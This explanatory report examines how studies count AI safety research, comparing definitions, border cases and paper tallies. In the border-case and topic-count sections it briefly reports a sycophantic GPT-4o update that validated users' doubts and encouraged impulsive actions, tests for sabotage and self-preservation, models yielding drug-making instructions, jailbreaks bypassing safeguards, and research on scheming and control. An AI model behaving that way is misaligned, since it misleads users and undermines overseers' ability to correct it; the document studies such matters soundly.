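| Single best fit, any-misuse rule | 52 | 28 | 0 | 80 |
| Multiple labels | 52 | 80 | 0 | 132 |
| Equal fractions | 26 | 54 | 0 | 80 |

For papers, the best approach is probably to publish counts that assign each paper to the one category that best fits its main purpose, alongside counts that allow multiple categories per paper. Readers can then see where the work is concentrated and how much of it serves a second purpose.

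### Why systemic risk comes to zero

Systemic risk has no papers under any method because the study included only papers about large-scale misuse or accidents. That rule excludes research on AI and jobs, or on people losing the habit of thinking for themselves. Delaney and colleagues also excluded "systemic AI safety", by which they mean reducing risk by changing the settings in which AI operates, such as using AI to strengthen computer security against AI-enabled attacks.

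The zero therefore doesn't measure how much work on systemic risk the three companies did. They have done some since. For example, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 to find out what kinds of personal guidance people ask Claude for. The study fits the Report's entry on human autonomy because it measures how people rely on a chatbot for decisions about their own lives, but a count that followed the 2024 rule would leave it out.

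Multi-agent safety looks like the approach closest to systemic risk. One of the study's examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions among trading programs helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. The study counted no papers on multi-agent safety, partly because its search missed relevant DeepMind research, including a set of tests called Melting Pot, for reasons such as the first author's affiliation or a title without the right keywords. Finding those papers might not have changed the systemic total, because Bengio and colleagues discuss failures among several AI agents under malfunctions.

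The same inclusion rule excluded work on social harms. Delaney and colleagues mention a large body of evaluations for privacy violations, stereotypes and hate speech, but their category covers only evaluations for large-scale risks. They also left out research on making a model forget particular people's data, including a 2024 paper with DeepMind authors, because it was less relevant to those risks. A count that includes work on social harms would therefore require a new search, since relabelling these 80 papers would not add the missing work.

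### Seven border cases

The seven cases below are harder to sort than work on catastrophic weapons or biased hiring tools. All seven count as safety work under a harm-inclusive boundary, as long as the work aims to prevent harm and not just to make a product more pleasant. Under a catastrophic-risk-focused boundary, three don't count, and whether the other four do depends on details.

| Work | Category by cause | Catastrophic-risk-focused boundary | Deciding reason |
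|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm | Malfunction | Out | Each failure endangers one person |
| Sycophancy | Malfunction | In only as part of tests for loss of control | What the developer is testing for |
| Sexual deepfakes | Malicious use | Out | The harm is grave but falls on individuals |
| Persuasion | Malicious use | In if the test is for severe, large-scale harm | The test's threshold |
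| Jailbreak resistance | Malicious use | In where it protects refusals about weapons or major cyberattacks | What the blocked requests could lead to |
| Privacy engineering | Malfunction for leaks, malicious use for theft | Out | The harm is exposure of personal data |
| Content moderation | Mostly malicious use | In for some filters | What each filter looks for |

#### Chatbots and self-harm

In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation into later ones. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others.

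The project belongs in two categories, malfunctions and malicious use. A chatbot that gives a suicidal user dangerous details has malfunctioned, since nobody set out to use it against someone else. If the user plans to hurt another person, the case is malicious use. The Report is less helpful here than its definitions suggest, because it mentions suicides after long chatbot conversations under both manipulation, which it lists as malicious use, and human autonomy, which it lists as a systemic risk. Anyone who sorts work by cause will therefore sometimes depart from the Report's placement, and should note where.

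Bengio and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, and 0.15% of them, about a million people a week, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The work still falls outside the narrow boundary if each conversation is a separate incident. But one faulty update reaches every user at once, so it could fairly be treated as a single accident with many possible victims. The severity rule therefore has to define what counts as one incident.

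OpenAI may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. If it does, the part that covers those dangers would count as safety work under the narrow definition, although the technique would be much the same.

#### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers.

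OpenAI published that account under "Product", not "Safety", even though the company acknowledged safety concerns in it, such as mental health and emotional over-reliance. Anyone counting only posts labelled "Safety" would miss it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time, and the company promised to add one. That test would count as safety work under the harm-inclusive boundary, but a change that only made the chatbot's tone less gushing would not.

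Sycophancy can also matter for loss of control, because a model whose answers match what its supervisors want to hear is harder to supervise. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the two companies tested each other's public models for sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. When sycophancy is tested alongside those other behaviors, it makes sense to count the sycophancy tests under the narrow definition too.

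Anthropic's later work on relationship advice counts only under the wide boundary, because the training reduces a social harm. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The company then trained newer models on relationship guidance, and it reports that Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in that area.

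This work also shows why team names are a poor guide to category. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team produced the relationship study, but its Safeguards team leads on conversations about emotional support, according to an Anthropic post that covers both self-harm and sycophancy. Assigning each team to one category would split the same problem between two categories.

#### Sexual deepfakes

Making a sexual image of someone without their consent is deliberate abuse, so work to prevent it belongs under malicious use. This work falls outside the narrow definition because the harm, though serious, is to individuals and doesn't involve mass casualties. A count based on the UK AI Security Institute's remit would still include work on child sexual abuse images.

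Deciding which developer work addresses the harm from sexual deepfakes is harder. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, credits Google DeepMind with strong watermarking. A watermark is a hidden signature that software can read to identify an image as AI-generated. It can help expose a fake, but Bengio and colleagues point out that some content does harm even when everyone knows it is synthetic. They describe filtering sexual material out of a model's training data as a promising way to make sexual deepfakes harder to produce. Watermarking fits better under deceptive content in general, with sexual deepfakes as a secondary label at most.

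#### Persuasion

The Future of Life Institute also lists Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation as progress by the company. The threshold applies only where severe harm could reasonably result, so tests against it fit the narrow boundary. An experiment on whether a chatbot can change people's minds about trivia fits only if the developer uses the result to judge a larger danger.

Models seem to become more persuasive as they become more capable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which each tenfold increase in training computation made models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. That is a good reason for frontier developers to test for persuasion, but it doesn't show that the resulting harm would be catastrophic. The severity column should record the harm being tested, regardless of the company's framework. Otherwise the same test would count as catastrophic-risk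 work at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from its framework.

#### Jailbreak resistance

A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. Anthropic's defences include "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on written rules about which content to allow and which to block. The Future of Life Institute mentions them as a constructive attempt in its "Existential Safety" domain, but it puts another defence, protecting safeguards from users who retrain a model, under "Current Harms". Both defences are meant to stop people from getting around a model's safeguards, so the heading a grader chooses doesn't establish how severe a harm the work addresses.

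It is better to classify a filter by what it blocks. A filter that blocks instructions for biological weapons counts under the narrow boundary. Techzine reports that in joint tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, some OpenAI models gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Preventing that is also jailbreak resistance, but illegal drug-making in ordinary quantities is not a mass-casualty risk. A defence that protects every refusal should get "both" in the severity column.

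#### Privacy engineering

In May 2025, OpenAI gave privacy as an example of a safety area in which it already had extensive tests, so its own use of "safety" is wide enough to include work on privacy.

Tests for accidental leaks of personal data belong under malfunction, and tests for deliberate extraction of that data belong under malicious use. Neither kind of exposure is likely to cause mass casualties. Protecting a model's weights from theft can look similar in records of engineers' time, but a stolen model could help someone build a weapon, so that work belongs under security against catastrophic misuse, not privacy.

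#### Content moderation

Anthropic runs several classifiers on Claude at the same time, each designed to detect a specific type of harm. The company also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to create spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions that steer Claude's response.

Treating all this as one project would put very different harms in the same category. Spam is a nuisance, child abuse images are a grave crime, and malware ranges from petty theft to attacks on hospitals or power grids. If the company publishes a list of its classifiers, whoever is counting can sort them one by one. For example, if there are ten of equal size and two of them detect weapons or major cyberattacks, the narrow count is two and the wide count is ten.

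Counting staff is harder, because the same engineers may maintain all ten filters. Without timesheets, dividing the engineers two to eight to match the number of filters would be a guess, because the weapons filters may take far more work than the rest. It would be more honest to report the whole team as "both" and give the narrow count as a range, from none of its members to all of them.

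## Company papers counted under different definitions

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers under a definition close to the one focused on catastrophic risk. Other researchers have used wider definitions and counted many more company papers. Their counts also covered different companies, years and kinds of document, so the definition alone can't explain the gap between two totals.

### Safety and reliability at five companies

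*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as "safety & reliability" research. Its data counted all of Google as "Google DeepMind".

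The definition covers work that identifies or reduces harms from AI, or makes models safer or more reliable, at any stage before or after release. It sets no minimum severity of harm, so it includes policy research and work on bias, privacy, addictive chatbots, power-seeking models and the theft of model weights. It is wider than a harm-inclusive boundary because work on reliability can count even when nobody would be hurt.

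Strauss and colleagues found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they added research papers and blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They left out system cards, the reports in which developers describe the tests they ran on a new model, so a good deal of published safety testing is missing.

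Strauss and colleagues sorted the papers in two stages. First they kept any paper whose title or abstract contained one of 23 keywords, including "safety", "bias", "testing" and "trust", which roughly halved the collection. They then used an OpenAI language model to reject most of the remaining papers and assign each of the rest to one of eight categories. They name the model as o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini at different points, and they don't report how often people agreed with its labels, so another team might have trouble reproducing the result.

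| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Other generative AI papers | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Safety share | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Safety and reliability papers, adjusted for authorship | 255 | 438 |
| Other generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship | 1,272 | 3,140 |
| Safety share, adjusted for authorship | 16.7% | 12.2% |

Safety papers make up 15.1% of the companies' unadjusted total, or 383 of 2,540. That total adds the 383 safety papers to the 2,157 papers that Strauss and colleagues label "All Generative AI". Despite the label, the 2,157 must exclude the safety papers, because the four unadjusted figures add up to 9,439 only if the two groups are separate. Dividing 383 by 2,157 would therefore overstate the safety share, at 17.8%.

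The adjusted rows divide credit for each paper among the institutions that produced it. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. Strauss and colleagues report adjusted shares of 16% for companies and 12% for universities. Companies lead by about four points with or without the adjustment, so the credit rule doesn't explain their lead.

The average for companies mostly reflects Google, which has 969 of the 1,527 adjusted papers. OpenAI and Anthropic together have 126, or 8%, so either could devote a far larger or smaller share of its papers to safety without changing the 16% average much.

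### Bias research and the 4% figure

Strauss and colleagues conclude that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from universities, but their charts show that companies still publish some papers on it, though apparently not many. One chart of company papers appears to order its eight categories by size, with ethics and bias fifth by number of papers and third by citations. Another, which breaks the papers down by institution, omits the number for any category with fewer than ten adjusted papers, so a company could have published nine papers on bias without a figure appearing. Each paper also has only one category, so a paper on training a model to be less biased may have been counted under "alignment".

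They also searched all the generative AI papers, not only the safety ones, for keywords on high-risk uses and problems. After the authorship adjustment, 67 company papers (4% of the companies' total) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' total) matched.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Share classed as safety and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 55% |
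| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Behaviour (sycophancy, persuasion, addiction) | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Commercial uses (advertising, hiring) | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

The company column adds up to 70 rather than 67, probably because some papers matched two areas. More than a third of the company papers are about accuracy. The list has no heading for bias or privacy, so the 4% doesn't measure work on social harms. The keywords for identifying medical papers are also incomplete, since they include "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient".

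The AI Disclosures Project's summary of the findings, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), restates the 4% as a claim that 96% of the companies' "safety" outputs deal only with concerns that arise before release. But the 67 papers are 4% of everything the companies published on generative AI, and many of them aren't safety papers. The last column of the table, which covers both groups together, allows a rough correction. If its figures also hold for company papers alone, about 32 of the 67 are safety papers, which is 12% of the companies' 255 safety papers and three times the share in the summary.

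Even 12% may understate the work on deployed systems, since a paper can study real use without containing any of the keywords. Strauss and colleagues had two language models separately review the testing and evaluation papers, and estimated that 15–35% of those papers dealt substantively with problems after release.

Their broader point, that companies publish little about how their products behave in use, is still plausible. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering in the collection, and two of those concern Google's advertising business. Yet Anthropic, for example, runs several such filters. Either companies do this work without writing papers about it, or the search missed the papers. In either case, published papers are a poor guide to how much moderation work companies do.

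### How much of the difference comes from the boundary

The count of 383 company papers uses a wider definition of safety than the count of 80, but the two counts also differ in several other ways. The definition alone may not explain why one is almost five times the other.

The study by Strauss and colleagues covered 63 months, and the one by Delaney and colleagues covered 31. The longer study added Microsoft and Meta. It also included Google Brain, a research group that the shorter study left out until the group merged with DeepMind in April 2023. The longer study included any paper with at least one company author, even if that person wasn't the first author.

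Strauss and colleagues' count of 383 covers a wider range of harms than the count of 80, but it includes only research on generative AI. A safety paper about a robot or an image classifier could therefore be among the 80 but not among the 383.

A rough calculation shows how much these differences could matter.

| Step | Strauss and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total papers | 383 | 80 | 4.8 |
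| Papers per month | 6.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Papers per month, with the wider count adjusted for authorship | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| The same, without Microsoft and Meta | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The third step uses the authorship adjustment in place of the shorter study's first-author rule, which is reasonable if a company's researchers are first authors about as often as they are any other kind of author. The fourth assumes that Microsoft and Meta, which wrote 28% of the companies' adjusted papers, also wrote 28% of the safety papers. Either assumption could be wrong. Dividing by months also ignores the growth in publishing over the period.

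The calculation shows only that differences unrelated to the definition of safety could produce most of the gap. The remaining ratio of 1.1 is not an estimate of the boundary's effect, which might be large, because the restriction to generative AI could be hiding much of it.

Seven of the eight categories mix work that a count focused on catastrophic risk would include with work it would leave out, so the categories don't settle the matter either.

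| Category | Could count under a catastrophic-risk-focused boundary | Counts only under a wider one |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Tests for help with weapons | Tests for everyday errors |
| Alignment | Deception and power-seeking | Making a chatbot more helpful |
| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Ransomware attacks on a very large scale | Addictive chatbots |
| Ethics and bias | Nothing obvious | Unfair treatment of marginalised groups |
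| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Agents that escape control | Shopping agents that get in each other's way |
| Interpretability and transparency | Finding hidden goals in a model | Explaining a refused loan |
| Policy and governance | Rules for frontier models | Standards on equity |
| Privacy and security | Theft of model weights | Leaks of personal data |

Subtracting ethics and bias from the total would give a ceiling for the narrow count, probably a very high one.

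A proper estimate would start from the individual papers. The AI Disclosures Project has put its code and supplementary materials on GitHub. A researcher could select the three companies' papers from the 31 months, apply the first-author rule, and have two people label each paper under both definitions. The number of papers that qualify only under the wider definition would then show how much the choice of definition changes the count, at least for generative AI.

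### Titles sorted by Gemini

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) checked whether publications matched the common belief among safety researchers that Anthropic puts more of its effort into safety than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He gave Google's Gemini model the titles and asked how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Then he fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

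OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's showed what Finke called a "very robust downwards trend". He concluded that Anthropic's reputation rests mostly on its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI. He also noted that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, which is a reason not to rank the companies.

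The post doesn't define safety. Unless Finke included a definition in his instructions to Gemini, the classification depends on what the model associates with the word, and it might treat a title about bias differently from one about weapons. Titles are also weak evidence of what a paper covers. For example, Anthropic's alignment blog has a post called "Putting up Bumpers", a title that doesn't indicate its subject.

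Finke also rounded each probability to yes or no. If Gemini gave each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, the expected number of safety posts would be four, but the rounded count would be zero. This matters most for work that serves both safety and capabilities, such as training on human feedback.

In one of two more serious objections, a reader pointed out that Finke had apparently searched only Anthropic's main research page and missed its separate alignment blog. The reader used Claude to list 15 examples of missing items. If half of the 86 posts Finke found were about safety, adding 15 safety posts would raise Anthropic's safety share from 50% to 57%. The missing items include Anthropic's account of its 2025 joint tests with OpenAI, so some of the decline may only reflect Anthropic moving its safety posts to another page. Finke accepted that he would need to produce a second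 version.

The other objection was that companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model. Suppose two companies each finish 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, and both publish 15 of the safety projects. The first also publishes 5 capabilities projects, and the second publishes 45. Safety then makes up 75% of the first company's publications and 25% of the second's, though it is 20% of the work at both. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share further.

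Finke replied that he would expect developers to publish successful capabilities research after about six months. His critic answered that frontier developers hardly ever publish it. The evidence on Google DeepMind somewhat supports the critic. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers it published fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If the withheld papers were mostly about capabilities, the safety share of its published papers would rise without any extra safety work, which could explain the slight improvement Finke saw.

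A third reader thought that none of the three companies does any work that could prevent AI from killing everyone. If only such work counts as safety, every company's share is zero and the companies can't be ranked by it.

### The Observatory's company table

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts AI safety articles from organisations around the world. It defines the field as research on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition sets no minimum severity for those side effects, and it covers work on bias, robustness, explainability, alignment, and monitoring and control.

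ETO calls this definition "broad by design", but it leaves out some social harms. Most research on privacy-preserving machine learning doesn't count, and neither does research on indirect effects, such as AI gradually destabilising governments. Policy research is less likely to count than technical work. A company with a large privacy group would therefore have more papers counted under the definition that Strauss and colleagues used, although both definitions are wide.

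Staff at the Georgetown centre labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote rules to imitate their labelling and kept only the rules that were right for at least 74% of the articles they matched. It used these rules to train a classifier, which it ran on every English-language AI article in its database. ETO's company table covers 2019 to 2024.

| Company | AI safety articles |
|---|---|
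| Google | 363 |
| Microsoft | 326 |
| IBM | 241 |
| Amazon | 194 |
| Tencent | 162 |
| Alibaba | 125 |
| Meta | 124 |
| Robert Bosch | 93 |
| Nvidia | 83 |
| Baidu | 76 |

OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten. Both are much smaller than Google, and academic databases can miss companies that publish on their own websites, as OpenAlex missed Anthropic. The table lists only raw counts, so it doesn't show whether Google gives safety a higher priority than IBM does or publishes more papers overall.

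Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is ahead of Nvidia in ETO's count, with 93 articles. It is also one of the most prolific corporate publishers on self-driving and other autonomous systems, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, so its safety articles are probably often about keeping a vehicle's software reliable on the road. Those articles fit ETO's definition well, but a count of work on loss of control or weapons would include few of them, and Bosch might drop out of the table.

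Google's rank among all organisations fell between editions of ETO's data. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, lists Google first among the three biggest producers of safety articles, with Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. In the 2019–2024 data, Google is seventh, behind six universities and research institutes. The period shifted by only one year, but ETO had also improved its records of where authors work. Better records may explain more of the fall than any change at Google.

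The earlier edition also put AI safety at about 2% of all AI research, far below the 16% that Strauss and colleagues found for companies. ETO's denominator was AI research of every kind, including medical imaging and robotics, from thousands of organisations, while Strauss and colleagues divided by generative AI papers from five companies.

### Checks on a published figure

1. **Try the definition on awkward papers.** One on privacy-preserving training and one on coding errors are a good start. Strauss and colleagues' definition admits both, while ETO's would probably exclude the first.
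2. **Add up the table.** If the parts don't reach the stated total, a row may mean something other than its label suggests, as "All Generative AI" does.
3. **Look for papers that ought to be there.** Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked a full record of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. They had credited OpenAI with 17,709 citations in all, so one missing record made a large difference to its apparent influence.
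4. **Work out who gets credit for a joint paper.** Suppose a paper has ten authors and only the last works at Google. Under the rules in ETO's *Documentation*, Google gets a whole article. Strauss and colleagues would give it a tenth of one. Delaney and colleagues would give it nothing, unless the paper was on the company's website.
5. **Find out where the documents came from.** A count may leave out system cards, a second company blog or research that never became a paper. If two companies publish in different places, the same search can treat them unequally.
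6. **Read a sample of the sorted papers.** Twenty that the classifier accepted and twenty that it rejected will often reveal a boundary that the written definition doesn't mention.
7. **Look for a later version.** When Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) published *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* in the journal *IEEE Access*, they described the same 1,178 papers as "risk and reliability" research. Someone comparing the two versions by their labels could think that the safety papers had disappeared.

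## Conference papers and the growth of safety research

Counts of company papers can change a lot when a search misses one blog. Conference proceedings are a more complete record because they list every accepted paper, whether from a company, a university or a non-profit. In machine learning, the big annual conferences publish much of the peer-reviewed research. Two teams have used proceedings to measure how fast safety research is growing, and the growth rate they find depends heavily on what counts as safety.

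### How Silva and Oduro sorted the papers

In November 2026 Silva and Oduro published a count of 69,290 main-track papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About three-quarters come from four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) and a fifth from three conferences on language technology. Three conferences on ethics and society supply the remaining 2.5%. Each paper belongs to one of four classes:

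| Class | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk |
| AI ethics | Harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions |
| Reliability and explanation | Robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models |
| General machine learning | Everything else |

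Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly to match the frontier safety frameworks that set out when companies must act. Their definition is much narrower than some technical definitions. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed 27% as safety and 63% as reliability or general machine learning.

Their rules for border cases also affect the counts. Training methods that protect privacy count as ethics, but attacks that extract training data from a language model count as safety. Research on fooling an image classifier counts as reliability, while research on fooling a chatbot counts as safety. That last rule probably accounts for some of the measured growth in safety research, because large language models were much less common in 2020. Similar research could count as reliability then and as safety in 2025 only because researchers had switched to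 a newer kind of system.

A cheap language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek first read each paper's title and abstract and kept the 8,374 papers that might concern safety or ethics. Another DeepSeek model, with longer instructions, then scored how central that concern was: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to others and 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers that scored 1, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

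### How far the labels can be trusted

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had Google's Gemma 4, a model from a different family, sort samples of the same papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the count, but kappa was only 0.46. Silva and Oduro call this label their weakest.

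Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree if one answer dominates, and here 77% of the papers passed. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this imbalance, was 0.79. The label is therefore probably more reliable than its kappa of 0.46 suggests, but still not very reliable.

The published figures also show which way the models disagreed. A kappa of 0.46 with 85% agreement implies a chance agreement of about 0.72:

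(0.85 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46) = 0.72

If the DeepSeek model passed 77% of papers, a chance agreement of 0.72 implies that Gemma passed about 91%, so using Gemma would have produced a noticeably larger count. One of the two researchers reviewed 34 papers that the models rated differently on centrality and agreed with DeepSeek's rating on 29. This supports the smaller count, although a reviewer from outside the project would have been a stronger check.

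### Thirteenfold growth or 2.4-fold growth

The table shows the same papers counted under two definitions of safety. Counting safety and ethics papers together is a fair approximation of a definition that includes harms, though it leaves out reliability work that could prevent injuries.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | About 13-fold |
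| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | About 1.3-fold |
| Safety plus ethics | 352 (5.1%) | 2,495 (12.4%) | About 2.4-fold |

A report on these 27,106 papers could accurately describe either a tiny subject that grew rapidly, using the safety row, or an established one that somewhat more than doubled its share, using the bottom row.

The ratios differ so much because ethics made up 90% of the combined papers in 2020 and then grew slowly. The safety share grew by a larger ratio, but the combined share rose more in percentage points (7.3, compared with 5.9 for safety). A claim about growth is therefore hard to interpret without the starting share.

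The growth ratio for safety papers is also sensitive to counting errors because it starts from only 34 papers. If the models missed 16 safety papers in 2020, the true number would be 50, and growth in the safety share would fall from 13-fold to about 9-fold. The combined figure would fall only from 2.4-fold to 2.3-fold.

The centrality score has an even larger effect. Silva and Oduro report that in every year the safety share after the second stage is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the share after the first. They conclude that the generous first stage doesn't explain the upward trend. That is true of the trend's direction, but a constant gap greatly changes the growth ratio. Adding 1.5 points to the second-stage shares gives about 2.0% in 2020 and 7.9% in 2025, which is fourfold growth instead of 13-fold. Most of that difference thus depends on the label on which the two models agreed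 least. If the same gap applies to ethics, growth in the combined share falls only from 2.4-fold to 1.9-fold.

Safety papers also overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213, but a lead of 69 is too small to rely on given that uncertainty. The lead was much clearer at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, at 1,255 to 836.

### A second count of the same conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, from the AI Safety Research Tracker project, found even faster growth. A DeepSeek model classified 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and counted 2,328 of them (4.2%) as safety. The share rose about 25-fold, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

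Much of the gap between 25-fold and 13-fold comes from the choice of years. The Tracker's series starts with nine safety papers in 2019. From 2020 to 2025, the years that Silva and Oduro covered, the Tracker's share of safety papers rose less than ninefold, from 0.7% to 6.1%.

The Tracker also uses four classes: "AI safety (frontier & misalignment)", truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. Its model assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper. A paper on racial bias would normally fall under ethics and fairness, so this count is narrow too.

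The two projects' shares for 2025, 6.1% and 6.4%, are close, but they aren't independent. Both used DeepSeek models, gave their classes nearly the same names and drew on many of the same papers. If their shared approach misclassifies a certain kind of paper, both counts will be wrong in the same way.

Growth can also be slower under a wide definition in other data. ETO's *AI safety*, which draws on many more sources, counts 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024 and reports growth of 66%. That figure is for the number of articles rather than their share, so it isn't directly comparable.

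### What a narrow safety class contains

Both teams set out to count research on highly capable systems and misalignment. Most of what they found consists of general methods.

| Main topic of the paper | Silva and Oduro | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
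| Dangerous-capability tests | 11 | 55 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |
| All safety papers | 2,182 | 2,328 |

In Silva and Oduro's data, the top three topics make up 72% of safety papers. The bottom four together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. The Tracker has more papers on those four topics (101, or 4.3%), perhaps partly because it includes 2026.

Silva and Oduro treat the 28 papers as all of the field's research on catastrophic risk, which is too strict. Each paper has one main topic, so a red-teaming paper about weapons instructions would not be among the 28. Research on supervising models more capable than their supervisors (113 papers), on monitoring (18), on the theory of agents (37) and on models deliberately built to misbehave (3) also bears on loss of control. Adding those papers to the 28 gives 199, or 9%.

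A definition of safety focused on catastrophic risk evidently still includes a lot of work that isn't specifically about catastrophes. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if it studies a toy model. One paper they classify as safety describes a way to interpret image generators and applies it to bias. The same method might help someone find a hidden goal, but the paper's classification doesn't show that anyone has used it that way.

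The count therefore depends on how directly a paper must address a catastrophe, as well as on which harms qualify:

| Rule | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic is control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |
| Silva and Oduro's safety class | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Safety plus ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |

The count in the middle row is 78 times the count in the top row, and adding ethics then only triples it. For conference papers, including or excluding general methods therefore changes the count far more than including or excluding bias and privacy. A methods note that mentions only bias and privacy leaves out the bigger decision.

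A stricter automatic filter may not solve this. The Tracker's team considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged it poorly and that people could also contradict one another.

### Race and the safety label

Silva and Oduro did the count to test an argument about race. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's claim that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all humanity. They argue that the usual definition of AI safety similarly determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose as mere bias.

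Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. In total, 254 papers focus on race, counting the two safety papers that discuss it in some depth. Nearly all of the 254 are in the ethics class, and only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

Silva and Oduro accept that their rules for classifying papers partly produce such results. They added three measures to avoid this problem, but one of them, how often safety papers discuss race, also depends on the rules. If the rules classify a paper on racial bias in chatbots as ethics, it can't be counted among the safety papers that mention race.

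The conferences where the papers appeared are better evidence. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers, while the four machine-learning conferences published only 12%, although they account for most of the papers in the data. Language conferences published 33%, more than their 21% share of all papers, so research on race is scarce at machine-learning conferences but not at technical conferences in general.

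The vocabulary measure also has some merit. In several papers, researchers found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Developers often call such tools safety measures, but the researchers called the harm an ethics problem. They may simply have chosen words that fairness reviewers would expect.

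Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe the harm is. The counts don't establish this, because they fit an ordinary division of labour between two research communities as well as a history of neglect. The same safety definition also excludes most privacy research, with 949 privacy papers classed as ethics, although privacy loss can affect anyone.

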